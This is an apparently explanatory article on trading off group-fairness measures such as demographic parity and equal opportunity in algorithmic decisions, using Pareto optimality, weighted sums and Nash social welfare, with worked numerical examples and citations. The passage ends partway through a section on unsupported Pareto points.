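# Maximising Nash social welfare to trade off several fairness objectives

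## Competing fairness objectives and Pareto-optimal trade-offs

Algorithmic fairness studies how automated decisions about loans, jobs, university places or bail affect different social groups. Researchers have proposed many numerical measures of fairness, and some of the most natural ones conflict, so changing the decision rule to improve one makes another worse. The extent of the conflict depends on which measures are used and how the groups differ. Nash social welfare, a criterion from bargaining theory, is one way to choose a compromise. It scores each outcome by multiplying the gains of each person or objective involved.

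### Measures of group fairness

When a decision-maker says yes or no to each of many people, a group's *selection rate* is the share of its members who receive a yes. A person is *qualified* if the outcome the decision-maker cares about would turn out well (for example, the borrower would repay or the student would graduate). A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who are qualified.

*Demographic parity* means equal selection rates across groups. Anyone can check it without knowing who was qualified, which is useful because that information is often unavailable. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show that a representativeness test in the anti-discrimination framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human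 Rights is the same as demographic parity.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) takes up two objections that earlier critics had made to demographic parity, which ignores whether applicants are qualified. First, a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages matched. This can happen without malice if the lender has little data on one of the groups. Second, when base rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even the perfect predictor, which accepts exactly the qualified people.

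Hardt and his co-authors instead proposed *equalised odds*, which requires equal selection rates across groups, both among qualified people and among unqualified people. Their weaker version, *equal opportunity*, keeps only the condition on qualified people. A perfect predictor satisfies both.

Stated like this, each measure is a test that a decision rule either passes or fails, but it is more useful to know how far the rule falls short. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) writes demographic parity, equal opportunity and several other measures as gaps. Each gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' rates, and zero is a perfect pass. One can then try to reduce a gap alongside other quantities that should also be small.

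### Why unequal base rates cause a conflict

Suppose a decision rule satisfies equalised odds. It selects the same share *t* of the qualified people in every group, and the same share *f* of the unqualified. A group with base rate *b* then has the selection rate

*b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

Subtract this expression for one group from the same expression for the other, and the difference in selection rates comes out as

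(difference in base rates) × (*t* − *f*)

Demographic parity requires that product to be zero. Either the groups have equal base rates, or *t* equals *f*, in which case qualified people have the same chance as unqualified people, as they would in a lottery. Bargh and colleagues give this proof, and *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of fairness definitions, states the same result.

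Bargh and colleagues use a mortgage example that illustrates the trade-off between fairness objectives. A bank has 6,000 applications from experienced workers, a third of whom repay on time, and 2,000 from young workers, a tenth of whom do. A classifier that shortlists 70 per cent of the good borrowers and 30 per cent of the bad ones in each group satisfies equalised odds, but it shortlists 43 per cent of the experienced workers and only 34 per cent of the young. If the bank lowers both groups' shortlisting rates to 30 per cent while still shortlisting 70 per cent of good borrowers, it shortlists 10 per cent of bad borrowers among experienced workers and about 26 per cent among young ones, so equalised odds no longer holds. The only classifier in the example that treats the groups equally on all these measures shortlists 30 per cent of good and bad borrowers alike, so it doesn't help the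 bank distinguish between them.

Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, give a version of the fairness "impossibility theorem" in which demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity (selected people are equally likely to be qualified whichever group they come from) cannot all hold at once outside special cases. The theorem does not rule out every combination of fairness measures. In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie (2025) examined which combinations of measures, out of seven common ones, a classifier can satisfy exactly over a range of unequal base rates. They found that every pair is possible, as are five of the 35 triples, but no set of four.

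Demographic parity and equal opportunity are therefore compatible in principle. Also requiring equal selection rates among the unqualified, which completes equalised odds, leaves only what Defrance and De Bie call "an essentially random classifier". If demographic parity and equal opportunity conflict in some application, base rates alone do not explain the conflict, and there must be some further restriction on the decision rule.

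### Seventy places for two hundred applicants

In a small example, groups A and B have 100 applicants each, of whom 50 are qualified in A and 20 in B. There are 70 places, as many as there are qualified applicants. The selector must take qualified people first within each group, so the only choice left is how many places each group gets.

| Places for A | Places for B | Qualified people chosen | Demographic-parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
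|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 15 | 65 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 20 | 70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 45 | 25 | 65 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 30 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 35 | 35 | 55 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 40 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Giving 50 places to A and 20 to B selects every qualified applicant and nobody else. The equal-opportunity gap is therefore 0, but the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.20, so the demographic-parity gap is 0.30. This equals the difference in base rates, as the formula above predicts for a perfect selector (*t* = 1, *f* = 0). Giving 35 places to each group reduces the demographic-parity gap to 0. B's places go to all 20 of its qualified applicants and 15 unqualified ones, while A has room for only 35 of its 50 qualified applicants. The selection rate among qualified applicants is 0.70 in A and 1 in B, so the equal-opportunity gap is 0.30.

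Between these two splits, the demographic-parity and equal-opportunity gaps always sum to 0.30, so narrowing one widens the other by the same amount. Each place moved from A to B lowers A's selection rate by 0.01 and raises B's by 0.01, which shrinks the demographic-parity gap by 0.02. It also takes a place from one of A's 50 qualified applicants, which lowers their selection rate by 0.02 and widens the equal-opportunity gap by 0.02.

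All of this depends on taking qualified people first. Without that rule, the selector could choose 35 qualified people from A and, from B, 14 qualified and 21 unqualified people. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 0.35 and see 70 per cent of their qualified members chosen, so both gaps would be zero. But compared with the equal split in the table, six qualified applicants in B would lose their places to six unqualified applicants in B. Among qualified people this is levelling down, because the gap closes by making one group worse off and the other no better off. The selection also fails equalised odds, since about 26 per cent of B's unqualified applicants get in and none of A's do. Only something like a lottery with a 35 per cent chance for each of the 200 applicants would satisfy that as well, and it would fill about a third of the places with qualified people.

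The rule represents the objective of choosing qualified people, which neither gap measures. The selection with no gaps includes 49 qualified people, while the splits between 35–35 and 50–20 include 55 to 70. An efficient compromise may not follow the rule, however. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), which studies trade-offs between a decision-maker's utility and group fairness, reports that for some fairness measures the best available compromises include rules that prefer people with lower chances of success. The rule is a reasonable assumption for most selectors, but without it the two gaps in the example would not conflict.

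### Dominance and the Pareto front

One outcome *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no feasible alternative dominates it. The *Pareto front* is the set of objective values that the Pareto-optimal outcomes reach. These terms come from welfare economics and are named after Vilfredo Pareto. Machine-learning researchers now apply the same definitions to decision policies. For example, *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) applies them to lending, where the objectives are the lender's loss and the unfairness of its loans.

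In the example the objectives are the two gaps, and smaller is better. Giving A 55 places produces gaps of 0.40 and 0.25, and giving it 50 places makes both gaps smaller. Giving A only 30 places produces gaps of 0.10 and 0.40, both larger than under the equal split. Every split that gives A more than 50 places or fewer than 35 is likewise worse on both gaps than some other split. Between those limits no split dominates any other, because reducing one gap increases the other by the same amount. Plotted with one gap on each axis, the front is a set of points on a straight line from (0.30, 0) to (0, 0.30).

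There are 71 ways to divide 70 places between the two groups, and 55 of them are dominated. The remaining 16 include the split chosen without regard to demographic parity and the one chosen without regard to equal opportunity. Pareto-optimality gives no reason to prefer a split between these two extremes to either of them. It is still a minimum standard, since anyone who cares only about these two gaps has no reason to choose a dominated split.

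Whether a policy is Pareto-optimal depends on the available alternatives, as the qualified-first rule showed, and on the population used to measure the objectives. Valdrighi and colleagues modelled lending in which repaying a loan raises a borrower's later credit score and defaulting lowers it. They took policies that were all Pareto-optimal on the original data and measured each again on the population its decisions had produced. On FICO credit-score data, with a lender that bears no cost for the people it rejects, fairer policies came to dominate those that gave fairness only a small weight. A trade-off that looks unavoidable in a fixed dataset may partly disappear once the decisions take effect. The 70-place example has no such dynamics, so its trade-off remains.

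### Weighted sums

The usual way to pick a point on the front is to multiply each objective by a fixed positive weight and choose the outcome with the best *weighted sum*. When the objectives are gaps, the best sum is the smallest. An outcome with that sum is Pareto-optimal because any outcome that dominated it would have an even smaller sum.

People have to choose the weights, because the optimisation does not determine them. In the procedure that Valdrighi and colleagues describe, the decision-maker minimises (1 − λ) times its own loss plus λ times unfairness, repeats this for many values of the fairness weight λ between 0 and 1, and presents the resulting policies to the stakeholders, who agree on one. Hsu and colleagues avoid explicit weights by setting a tolerance for each fairness gap and searching for the smallest adjustment to a model's scores that keeps every gap within its tolerance.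 A practitioner still has to decide how much violation of each measure is acceptable, which is much the same judgement as choosing weights.

In the 70-place example, the weighted sum is a poor way even to generate options. The two gaps always add up to 0.30 along the front, so a weight of 0.51 on demographic parity and 0.49 on equal opportunity selects the equal split, while swapping the weights gives A 50 places. Changing each weight by 0.02 therefore changes who gets 15 of the places. With exactly equal weights, all 16 splits tie. No choice of weights singles out a split in the middle, where most people looking for a compromise would presumably want to be.

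Weighted sums can also fail when the front is not straight. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) trade off fairness in the actions a policy takes against fairness in the outcomes that follow, for instance equal admission to a training programme against equal chances of a job afterwards. They note that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies altogether when the set of available policies is non-convex, as it is for many common models. A set is non-convex if some blend of two of its members lies outside it.

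Holden-Sim, Leech and Aitchison (2020) argue in *Legally grounded fairness objectives* that minimising a weighted combination of fairness measures seems reasonable if no single measure is the true one, but that people disagree about the weights because their values differ, and there may be no correct answer. They propose basing the weights on law, by estimating the damages a court would award to people whom the system classified differently from the way the court's preferred measure would have. They tested this on data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Adjusting the thresholds for each group cut the demographic-parity gap from 0.236 to 0.029 and the gap in false alarms (people wrongly labelled high risk) from 0.162 to 0.033. But the gap in how often a high-risk label proved correct rose from 0.062 to 0.154, and accuracy fell from 67.0 to 65.7 per cent.

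The solution also depended heavily on the costs assigned to changing predictions. When Holden-Sim and colleagues assigned a cost only to changing a prediction to high risk, the lowest-cost thresholds were a compromise between two measures. When they assigned a cost only to the opposite change, a compromise cost more, and the lowest-cost thresholds satisfied only one measure. Courts may well be better placed than programmers to set these costs, but the example is not reassuring for anyone who has to estimate them.

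Nash social welfare has no weights to set in its basic form, but someone must still choose what to multiply and the baseline from which to measure each gain. The factors can be gains on the fairness measures themselves, here reductions in the two gaps, or the welfare of groups A and B. These are different problems and may have different answers. Most of the machine-learning research has worked on the welfare of groups. For both problems, it matters whether maximising the product always gives a point on the Pareto front, and whether that point is a good one.

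## The Nash social welfare criterion and its axioms

A *player* is whoever or whatever owns one factor of the product, whether a group of people or a fairness measure. Each player has a *reference point*, a baseline level of welfare or fairness, and its *gain* is how far an outcome improves on that baseline. For *n* players with gains *g*₁ to *g*ₙ, the Nash social welfare of an outcome is

*g*₁ × *g*₂ × … × *g*ₙ

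and the criterion selects the feasible outcome with the largest product. It compares only outcomes that leave every player at or above its reference point, because otherwise two losses would multiply to a positive number.

Suppose two players have three options, with the gains shown in brackets.

| Option | Sum | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| (6, 3) | 9 | 18 | 3 |
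| (4, 3.5) | 7.5 | 14 | 3.5 |

The sum of the gains is highest at (9, 1), where the second player gets very little. The product is highest at (6, 3). Maximising the smaller gain leads to (4, 3.5), which gives the first player 2 units less than (6, 3) and the second only half a unit more. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, describe the Nash criterion as a "sweet spot" between maximising total welfare and maximising the welfare of the worst-off.

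### Equivalent forms and weights

Some authors use the geometric mean of the gains (the *n*th root of their product), and others use the sum of their logarithms. All three forms rank outcomes with positive gains in the same order, since a larger product has a larger root and logarithm. For the options above, the geometric means are 3, 4.24 and 3.74, and the sums of natural logarithms are 2.20, 2.89 and 2.64.

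The forms differ when an algorithm finds only an approximate maximum, as Barman, Krishna and colleagues (2022) point out in *Nash Welfare Guarantees for Fair and Efficient Coverage*. If the best possible geometric mean is 100, an outcome with 90 per cent of the best sum of logarithms has a geometric mean of about 63. If the best is 10,000, an outcome at the same 90 per cent has a geometric mean of only about 3,980.

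A weighted version raises each gain to a power and maximises the product *g*₁^*w*₁ × … × *g*ₙ^*w*ₙ, or equivalently the sum of *w*ᵢ × log *g*ᵢ. Weights of 1 give the plain product and weights of 1/*n* give the geometric mean. The ranking is the same for any equal weights, but unequal weights can change it. In the example, (6, 3) stays the best option as long as the first player has between about 28 and 73 per cent of the total weight.

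The choice of players can also affect the weighting. In the textbook chapter *Cardinal Welfarism*, the economist Hervé Moulin describes a manager who divides radio time between stations for people sharing a room. Each person likes exactly one station. If every person is a player, the Nash criterion gives each station airtime in proportion to its number of fans, so 80 fans of one station and 20 of another produce an 80–20 split. If the two groups of fans are the players instead, with equal weights, the split is 50–50. Multiplying the gains of individuals is equivalent here to multiplying the gains of groups weighted by their size.

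### Percentage changes and players near zero

A 10 per cent rise in a player's gain *g* adds the same amount to log *g*, about 0.095, whatever the gain was before, because log(1.1 × *g*) = log *g* + log 1.1. If the gains are (6, 3), raising either the first player's gain by 0.6 or the second's by 0.3 increases the product from 18 to 19.8.

Network engineers call the criterion *proportional fairness*. According to *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), it first appeared in telecommunications, as a way to control transmission rates. An outcome is proportionally fair if, for every move to another feasible outcome, the percentage changes in the players' gains add up to zero or less. Moving from (6, 3) to (9, 1) changes the gains by +50 and −67 per cent, and moving to (4, 3.5) changes them by −33 and +17 per cent. Both totals are about −17, so (6, 3) meets this condition.

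A proportionally fair outcome always maximises the product, but the converse can fail if the feasible set is not convex. Suppose the only options are (1, 1) and (3, 0.3). The product is higher at (1, 1), but moving to (3, 0.3) changes the players' gains by +200% and −70%, which sum to more than zero, so (1, 1) is not proportionally fair. If the players could also choose a lottery between the two, a small chance of (3, 0.3) would raise the product of expected gains above 1, so (1, 1) would no longer maximise it.

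As a gain approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit. Raising one player's gain from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as raising another's from 50 to 100, and no benefit to others can make up for a player who gains nothing. This protects small or badly served players from being ignored. It also gives a lot of influence to any player whose gain is hard to raise, and a small measurement error in that gain can change which outcome ranks first.

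If every feasible outcome leaves someone with nothing, the product of people's values is always zero, and the criterion ranks all outcomes equally unless a tie-breaking rule is added. One remedy is to add a constant to each person's value. Barman and colleagues study problems such as rationing electricity, where a household's value is the number of periods in which it has power, and they add 1 to each household's count. They show that without the extra 1, no multiplicative approximation guarantee is possible for their problem.

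### From bargaining to social welfare

The criterion is named after John Nash. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who could cooperate to their mutual benefit in more than one way, and asked how much each should expect to get. He measured each person's gain relative to what they would have without cooperating. His answer was the agreement that maximises the product of their gains.

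In Nash's example, Bill and Jack own nine items between them and have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Based on how much each man values each item, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill had kept the ball, the gains would have been 14 and 4, with a larger total (18 instead of 17) but a smaller product (56).

A second paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950), derived a solution for a wider class of games in two ways. One used axioms, and the other modelled the negotiation as a game in which each player acts separately.

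In *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, Nakamura and Kaneko (1979) later extended Nash's approach from bargaining to ranking the alternatives open to a whole society. They assumed that there is an "origin", an alternative that is one of the worst states for everyone, and proved that the Nash social welfare function is the only one that satisfies several criteria of rationality. The origin replaces Nash's failed negotiation as the reference point. This matters ethically because someone who would do well without an agreement has an advantage in Nash's problem, but loses it when everyone's gain is measured from a state that is terrible for all.

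### The four axioms

Nash first set out conditions that a reasonable solution should meet, then showed that only maximising the product meets them.

*Pareto-optimality* here excludes an agreement only if another is better for both players. Maximising the product of gains also satisfies the usual, slightly stronger definition when all gains are positive. *Symmetry* requires the players to gain equally if swapping them leaves the set of available gains unchanged. Nash justified this as expressing equal bargaining skill.

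*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that removing options nobody chose should not change the choice. Nash argued that two people who would settle on a certain bargain from a large set should also be willing to rule out some of the other bargains in advance. Not everyone accepts this axiom, and Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different solution from a different set of four axioms.

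*Invariance to rescaling* requires that multiplying all of one player's gains by a positive number should not change which agreement the players reach. Nash built this into his definition of utility rather than listing it with the other assumptions. He inferred people's utilities from their choices between lotteries, which reveal no natural zero or unit. Setting the value of no cooperation to zero fixes the zero but leaves the unit arbitrary.

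The proof is short, and the three options can illustrate it. If the players can also agree on any lottery over these options and the no-agreement outcome, the set of expected gains is convex. The product of gains is still largest at (6, 3).

Invariance lets us divide the first player's gains by 6 and the second's by 3. The option (6, 3) becomes (1, 1), while (9, 1) becomes (1.5, 0.33) and (4, 3.5) becomes (0.67, 1.17). The rescaled gains sum to 2 at (1, 1) and to about 1.83 at each of the others. Every lottery between these options also has a total of 2 or less, so the whole set lies on or below the line where the gains sum to 2.

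Convexity guarantees this in general. Suppose some point lay above the line, say (2.5, 0.3). Its product is 0.75, but a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of it and a 90 per cent chance of (1, 1) gives expected gains of 1.15 and 0.93. Their product is about 1.07, which contradicts the assumption that (1, 1) has the largest product.

The next step is to enclose the set in a large square that has one side along the line and is symmetric between the players. If everything in the square were available, symmetry would require equal gains, and Pareto-optimality would leave only (1, 1). The original set has fewer options but still contains (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives (1, 1) remains the solution. Undoing the rescaling gives (6, 3). The same reasoning extends to more players, and *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) describes proportional fairness on a convex set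 as the *n*-player version of Nash's solution.

These axioms were meant for people who bargain. Arguments that rely on bargaining skill or on agreeing to give up options do not apply to demographic parity and equal opportunity. If these two measures are the players, symmetry is a judgement that they matter equally, which somebody has to defend. Convexity also requires a decision-maker willing to choose between decision rules at random.

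### Changing the units

Multiply the second player's gains by 10, as if someone had switched from centimetres to millimetres.

| Option after rescaling | Sum | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 10) | 19 | 90 | 9 |
| (6, 30) | 36 | 180 | 6 |
| (4, 35) | 39 | 140 | 4 |

The sum is now highest in the last row, where it was lowest before, and the smaller gain is now highest in the first row. The product is still highest for the middle option, because every product is ten times as large as before, which leaves their order unchanged.

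This is useful when objectives have no common unit. One player's gain may be in money and another's in percentage points, and writing a rate as a percentage instead of a fraction multiplies it by 100. If the rule maximises the sum, each such choice of unit acts as a weight. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that developers who maximise Nash social welfare need not tune the relative scales of their rewards. Moulin adds a strategic advantage. People who report their own utilities can benefit from exaggerating them if the rule maximises the sum, and from understating them if it maximises the minimum, but neither helps if it maximises the product.

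The invariance covers multiplication but not addition. If the second player's original gains each rise by 10, the products become 99, 78 and 54, and the first option wins. Adding a constant moves the reference point, which can change the ranking by product but not by sum. For the same reason, adding 1 to keep gains away from zero destroys the invariance to multiplication. With 1 added to both players' original gains, (6, 3) still has the highest product. But dividing the second player's gains by 10 before adding 1 to both players' gains gives products of 11, 9.1 and 6.75, so the first option wins.

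Invariance to rescaling also means giving up comparisons between players. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) observes that a strong axiom, that the parties' utilities are not comparable, is central to Nash's proof. Suppose all the numbers in the two tables were in the same unit, such as extra years of healthy life. The middle option would then give the second player half as much as the first in the original table, but five times as much in the rescaled one. This difference would matter to anyone who gives priority to the worse-off, but the criterion selects the same option in both cases.

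Whether this is a serious loss depends on what the gains represent. In the radio example, the gains reflect tastes in music, and it seems reasonable to ignore how intensely each person claims to enjoy a station. Moulin contrasts this with the case of a rescuer who can reach only one of five sinking boats. The rescuer should surely go to the one carrying the most people, as maximising the sum recommends. If the radio were broadcasting news from home to people from five towns, he finds equal time for each town more appealing, however many people came from each.

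### The alpha-fairness family

Nash social welfare belongs to a family of welfare functions with a single parameter, alpha. Moulin derives the family from a few conditions on a continuous ranking that treats players alike and rises with each player's gain. If players whose gains do not change have no effect on a comparison, the ranking must come from adding up some function of each gain. If multiplying everyone's gains by the same number also leaves the ranking unchanged, that function must be a power or a logarithm. The last condition, the Pigou–Dalton principle, requires that welfare not fall when some gain moves from a better-off player to a worse-off one, provided the total stays the same and the gap between them shrinks. This excludes powers above 1, which reward inequality.

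Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, who propose welfare functions as a general approach to fairness in AI, write the result as

*W* = (*g*₁^(1−α) + … + *g*ₙ^(1−α)) / (1 − α)

for any α of at least 0 other than 1, and as the sum of log *g*ᵢ when α = 1. An alpha of 0 gives the plain sum, an alpha of 1 gives Nash social welfare, and as alpha grows without limit the ranking approaches one that puts the worst-off player first. *Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale* (2018) traces the functions to the economist Anthony Atkinson, who used them to rank income distributions, with alpha expressing aversion to inequality. From an alpha of 1 upwards, all gains must be strictly positive, as *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) specifies.

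Alpha determines how large a loss to a better-off player is justified by a small gain to a worse-off one. If the better-off player has *g*ⱼ and the worse-off player has *g*ᵢ, the loss can be at most (*g*ⱼ/*g*ᵢ)^α times the gain. When the players have 6 and 3, this factor is 1 for the sum (α = 0), 2 for Nash social welfare (α = 1) and 4 for α = 2.

The *generalised means* are another way of writing the same family. Each is the *p*th root of the average of the gains raised to the power *p*. A *p* of 1 gives the ordinary average, *p* approaching 0 gives the geometric mean, and *p* approaching minus infinity gives the smallest gain. For positive gains, the generalised mean with *p* = 1 − α ranks outcomes exactly as alpha fairness does.

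In the three-option example, any alpha between about 0.3 and 3.4 selects (6, 3). Multiplying the second player's gains by 10 narrows the range for the same option to between about 0.5 and 2.2, and larger multipliers narrow it further towards 1. When alpha is not 1, multiplying a player's gains by *c* multiplies that player's term in the sum by *c*^(1−α), which works like a change of weight. When alpha is 1, it only adds the constant log *c* to every outcome's sum. Moulin reports that the Nash function is the only welfare function, even outside the alpha family, that is independent of each player's own scale. Within the family, the argument for an alpha of exactly 1 is strong if the players' units are arbitrary, and much weaker if their gains are comparable.

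Another argument for the product comes from dividing indivisible goods. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that maximising the product yields an allocation that is *envy-free up to one good*, meaning that anyone who envies another person's bundle would stop if one item were removed from it. This assumes that each person's value for a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, and that some allocation gives everyone a positive value. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) shows that no other rule that maximises a continuous, strictly increasing function of people's utilities can guarantee even envy-freeness up to *k* goods, for any fixed *k*. These results support the product when the players are people receiving goods, but they don't apply when the players are fairness measures, which don't receive bundles.

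## Why maximising the product gives a Pareto-optimal solution

Nash made Pareto-optimality an axiom and worked with convex sets of options. The outcome with the largest product of gains is Pareto-optimal on any set of options, convex or not, provided a few conditions hold.

Charkhgard, Keshanian and colleagues (2022), in *The Magic of Nash Social Welfare in Optimization*, turn the criterion into a general optimisation problem, the *Nash social welfare program*. Suppose there are *p* objectives and larger values are better. Write *z*ᵢ(*x*) for the value of objective *i* under decision *x*, and *d*ᵢ for its reference point. The program is to maximise

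(*z*₁(*x*) − *d*₁) × … × (*z*ₚ(*x*) − *d*ₚ)

over the feasible decisions that leave every objective at or above its reference point. Charkhgard and his co-authors note that one can construct such a program for any optimisation problem, with one objective or several, and argue that its solutions can be more desirable in practice. The objectives could be the welfare of groups A and B, or they could be fairness measures. The proof is the same for both.

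### The proof

Let *x* be a solution of the program with a product above zero, so that every gain is positive. Suppose that some feasible outcome *y* dominates *x*.

1. No player does worse under *y* than under *x*, so *y* also leaves everyone at or above the reference point and is a legitimate candidate.
2. Moving from *x* to *y* raises at least one factor of the product and lowers none.
3. All the factors are positive, so the product rises.

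But *x* has the largest product, so no such *y* can exist. For example, if *x* has gains of (6, 3), an outcome with gains of (6, 4) would raise the product from 18 to 24.

The proof compares *x* with *y* directly, without using a blend of the two, so it does not require convexity. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) relies on this when it uses the product to score sets of solutions without assuming convexity. Several outcomes can then tie for the largest product, as (1, 4) and (4, 1) do, but the proof applies to each of them. *Fairness under Equal-Sized Bundles* (2025) calls the Pareto optimality of these outcomes well known, citing Caragiannis and colleagues, and proves it again for the case where everyone must receive the same number of goods.

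### Conditions and counterexamples

The program's constraint excludes negative gains because the product of two losses is positive. Without it, an option with gains of (−3, −4) and a product of 12 would beat one with gains of (2, 3) and a product of 6, even though the first harms both players. Aldridge (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Matching*, gets the same effect by setting the product to zero if anyone loses, and *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) does so by treating the logarithm of any zero or negative gain as minus infinity.

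A solution that maximises the product is guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal only if the maximum is above zero. If the only options are (0, 1) and (0, 5), both products are zero, so the first option ties for the maximum although the second dominates it. This can happen whenever a single player cannot gain. Aldridge studies how to match people to objects such as schools or jobs, and sets each person's reference point at their expected value from a random assignment. Someone who values every object equally then has a gain of zero under every assignment, so all assignments tie, including wasteful ones. Aldridge's proof that a maximum is Pareto-optimal overlooks this case. A fairness measure that no feasible policy can improve would cause the same problem.

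*Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025) describes the usual fix, which is to find the largest set of players who can all have positive gains at once, then maximise the product of only their gains. The result is Pareto-optimal because a dominating outcome would either raise that product or give positive gains to a larger set. There may be several largest sets. For example, when two people want the same indivisible item, each of them alone is a largest set, and the rule doesn't determine which set to use.

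Maximising a weighted product guarantees a Pareto-optimal solution only if every weight is positive. If the second player's weight is zero, (5, 1) ties with (5, 3), even though (5, 3) is better for that player. Zero weights also weaken the guarantee for weighted sums. According to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a weighted sum with some zero weights guarantees only *weak* Pareto-optimality, meaning that no alternative is better on every objective.

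The proof needs a global maximum, the largest product among all feasible outcomes. A local maximum may not be Pareto-optimal. Suppose a model has one adjustable setting and, as it increases, both gains rise to 2, fall, and then rise to 3. An algorithm that starts near the first peak and tries only small changes will stop at (2, 2), which (3, 3) dominates.

The product must also have a maximum. *Harm Ratio* (Ebadian, Freeman and Shah, 2024) gives the example of a person who may receive any fraction of a good except the whole of it. Every allocation can be improved slightly, so none is best. A maximum always exists when the list of options is finite or the set of possible gains is closed and bounded.

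Fairness gaps, like costs, are better when they are smaller, so multiplying them directly doesn't work. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) explains why for the division of chores. Maximising the product of people's costs gives chores to those who dislike them most, and minimising it just gives one person a cost of zero.

Both failures appear in the example with 70 places for 200 applicants. Maximising the product of the two gaps would give every place to one group, producing a demographic-parity gap of 0.70 and an equal-opportunity gap of 1. Minimising the product would select either end of the Pareto front, where one gap is zero and the other is 0.30.

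Subtracting each gap from a reference level solves the problem. If that level is 0.30 for both gaps, the resulting gains add up to 0.30 everywhere on the front, and their product is largest where they are closest to equal. This happens when A gets 42 or 43 places, where one gain is 0.14 and the other is 0.16. No weighted sum could single out these splits, although a different reference level could change the choice.

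### Outcomes close to the maximum

Algorithms often stop short of the exact maximum. Suppose one finds an outcome whose product is at least 1 − *e* times the largest possible, for some small *e*, and suppose another outcome would multiply all *p* gains by more than *k*. The product of that other outcome would be more than *k*^*p* × (1 − *e*) times the largest possible. Since no product can exceed the largest, *k*^*p* × (1 − *e*) must be less than 1. So no outcome raises all *p* gains by more than a factor of

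(1 − *e*)^(−1/*p*)

If an outcome achieves 95 per cent of the maximum product, no alternative can raise every player's gain by more than 2.6 per cent with two players, or by more than 0.5 per cent with ten. The outcome may still be dominated, because an alternative could raise one player's gain by up to 5.3 per cent and leave the others unchanged.

If the best geometric mean is at most *c* times the one found, no outcome can raise every gain by more than a factor of *c*. For indivisible goods, *A Better-than-$e^{1/e}$ Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare under Additive Valuations* (2026) reports that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a *c* below 1.069 unless P = NP (every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve). Its own algorithm guarantees a *c* slightly below 1.445, which does not rule out another allocation that makes everyone about 44 per cent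 better off. The allocation found could therefore be far from Pareto-optimal, so it matters whether "maximising" Nash social welfare means finding the exact maximum or only approximating it with a guarantee of this kind.

### Other welfare functions pass the same test

The proof relies only on the product rising when one gain rises and no other falls. The same argument shows that maximising any *strictly increasing* welfare function, meaning one with this property, gives a Pareto-optimal outcome. Weighted sums with positive weights are strictly increasing. One example is 1,000 × *g*₁ + *g*₂, and maximising it can mean giving up a large benefit to the second player for a much smaller one to the first. Alpha fairness is also strictly increasing at any finite alpha, provided the gains are positive where the formula requires it. The minimum of two gains is not, since it is 3 for both (3, 3) and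 (3, 9).

*Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two very different allocations are both Pareto-optimal. A daycare centre has two packs of chocolates and two packs of gummy bears for Alice and Bob. Alice values a pack of chocolates at 100 and a pack of gummy bears at 15, while Bob values them at 1 and 10. Maximising the sum of their values gives everything to Alice. Maximising the product gives Alice the chocolates and Bob the gummy bears. Both allocations are Pareto-optimal because, in each, neither child can gain value without the other losing some.

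So Pareto-optimality, which rules out dominated outcomes, is not by itself a reason to prefer the product. An argument for the product has to rest on other properties, such as its independence of units, which parts of the Pareto front it can reach, and how much it guarantees each player.

### Unsupported points

*ParetoChat* (2026) calls a Pareto-optimal point *supported* if some weighted sum with positive weights selects it, and *unsupported* otherwise. Unsupported points arise when the Pareto front bends inwards or consists of separate points.

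Consider a front of five points. Both objectives are to be maximised, and the reference point is (2, 2).

| Outcome | Gains | Sum of gains | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5.5) | (0, 3.5) | 3.5 | 0 |
| (2.25, 4.5) | (0.25, 2.5) | 2.75 | 0.625 |
| (3.25, 3.5) | (1.25, 1.5) | 2.75 | 1.875 |
| (4.25, 2.5) | (2.25, 0.5) | 2.75 | 1.125 |
| (5.5, 2) | (3.5, 0) | 3.5 | 0 |

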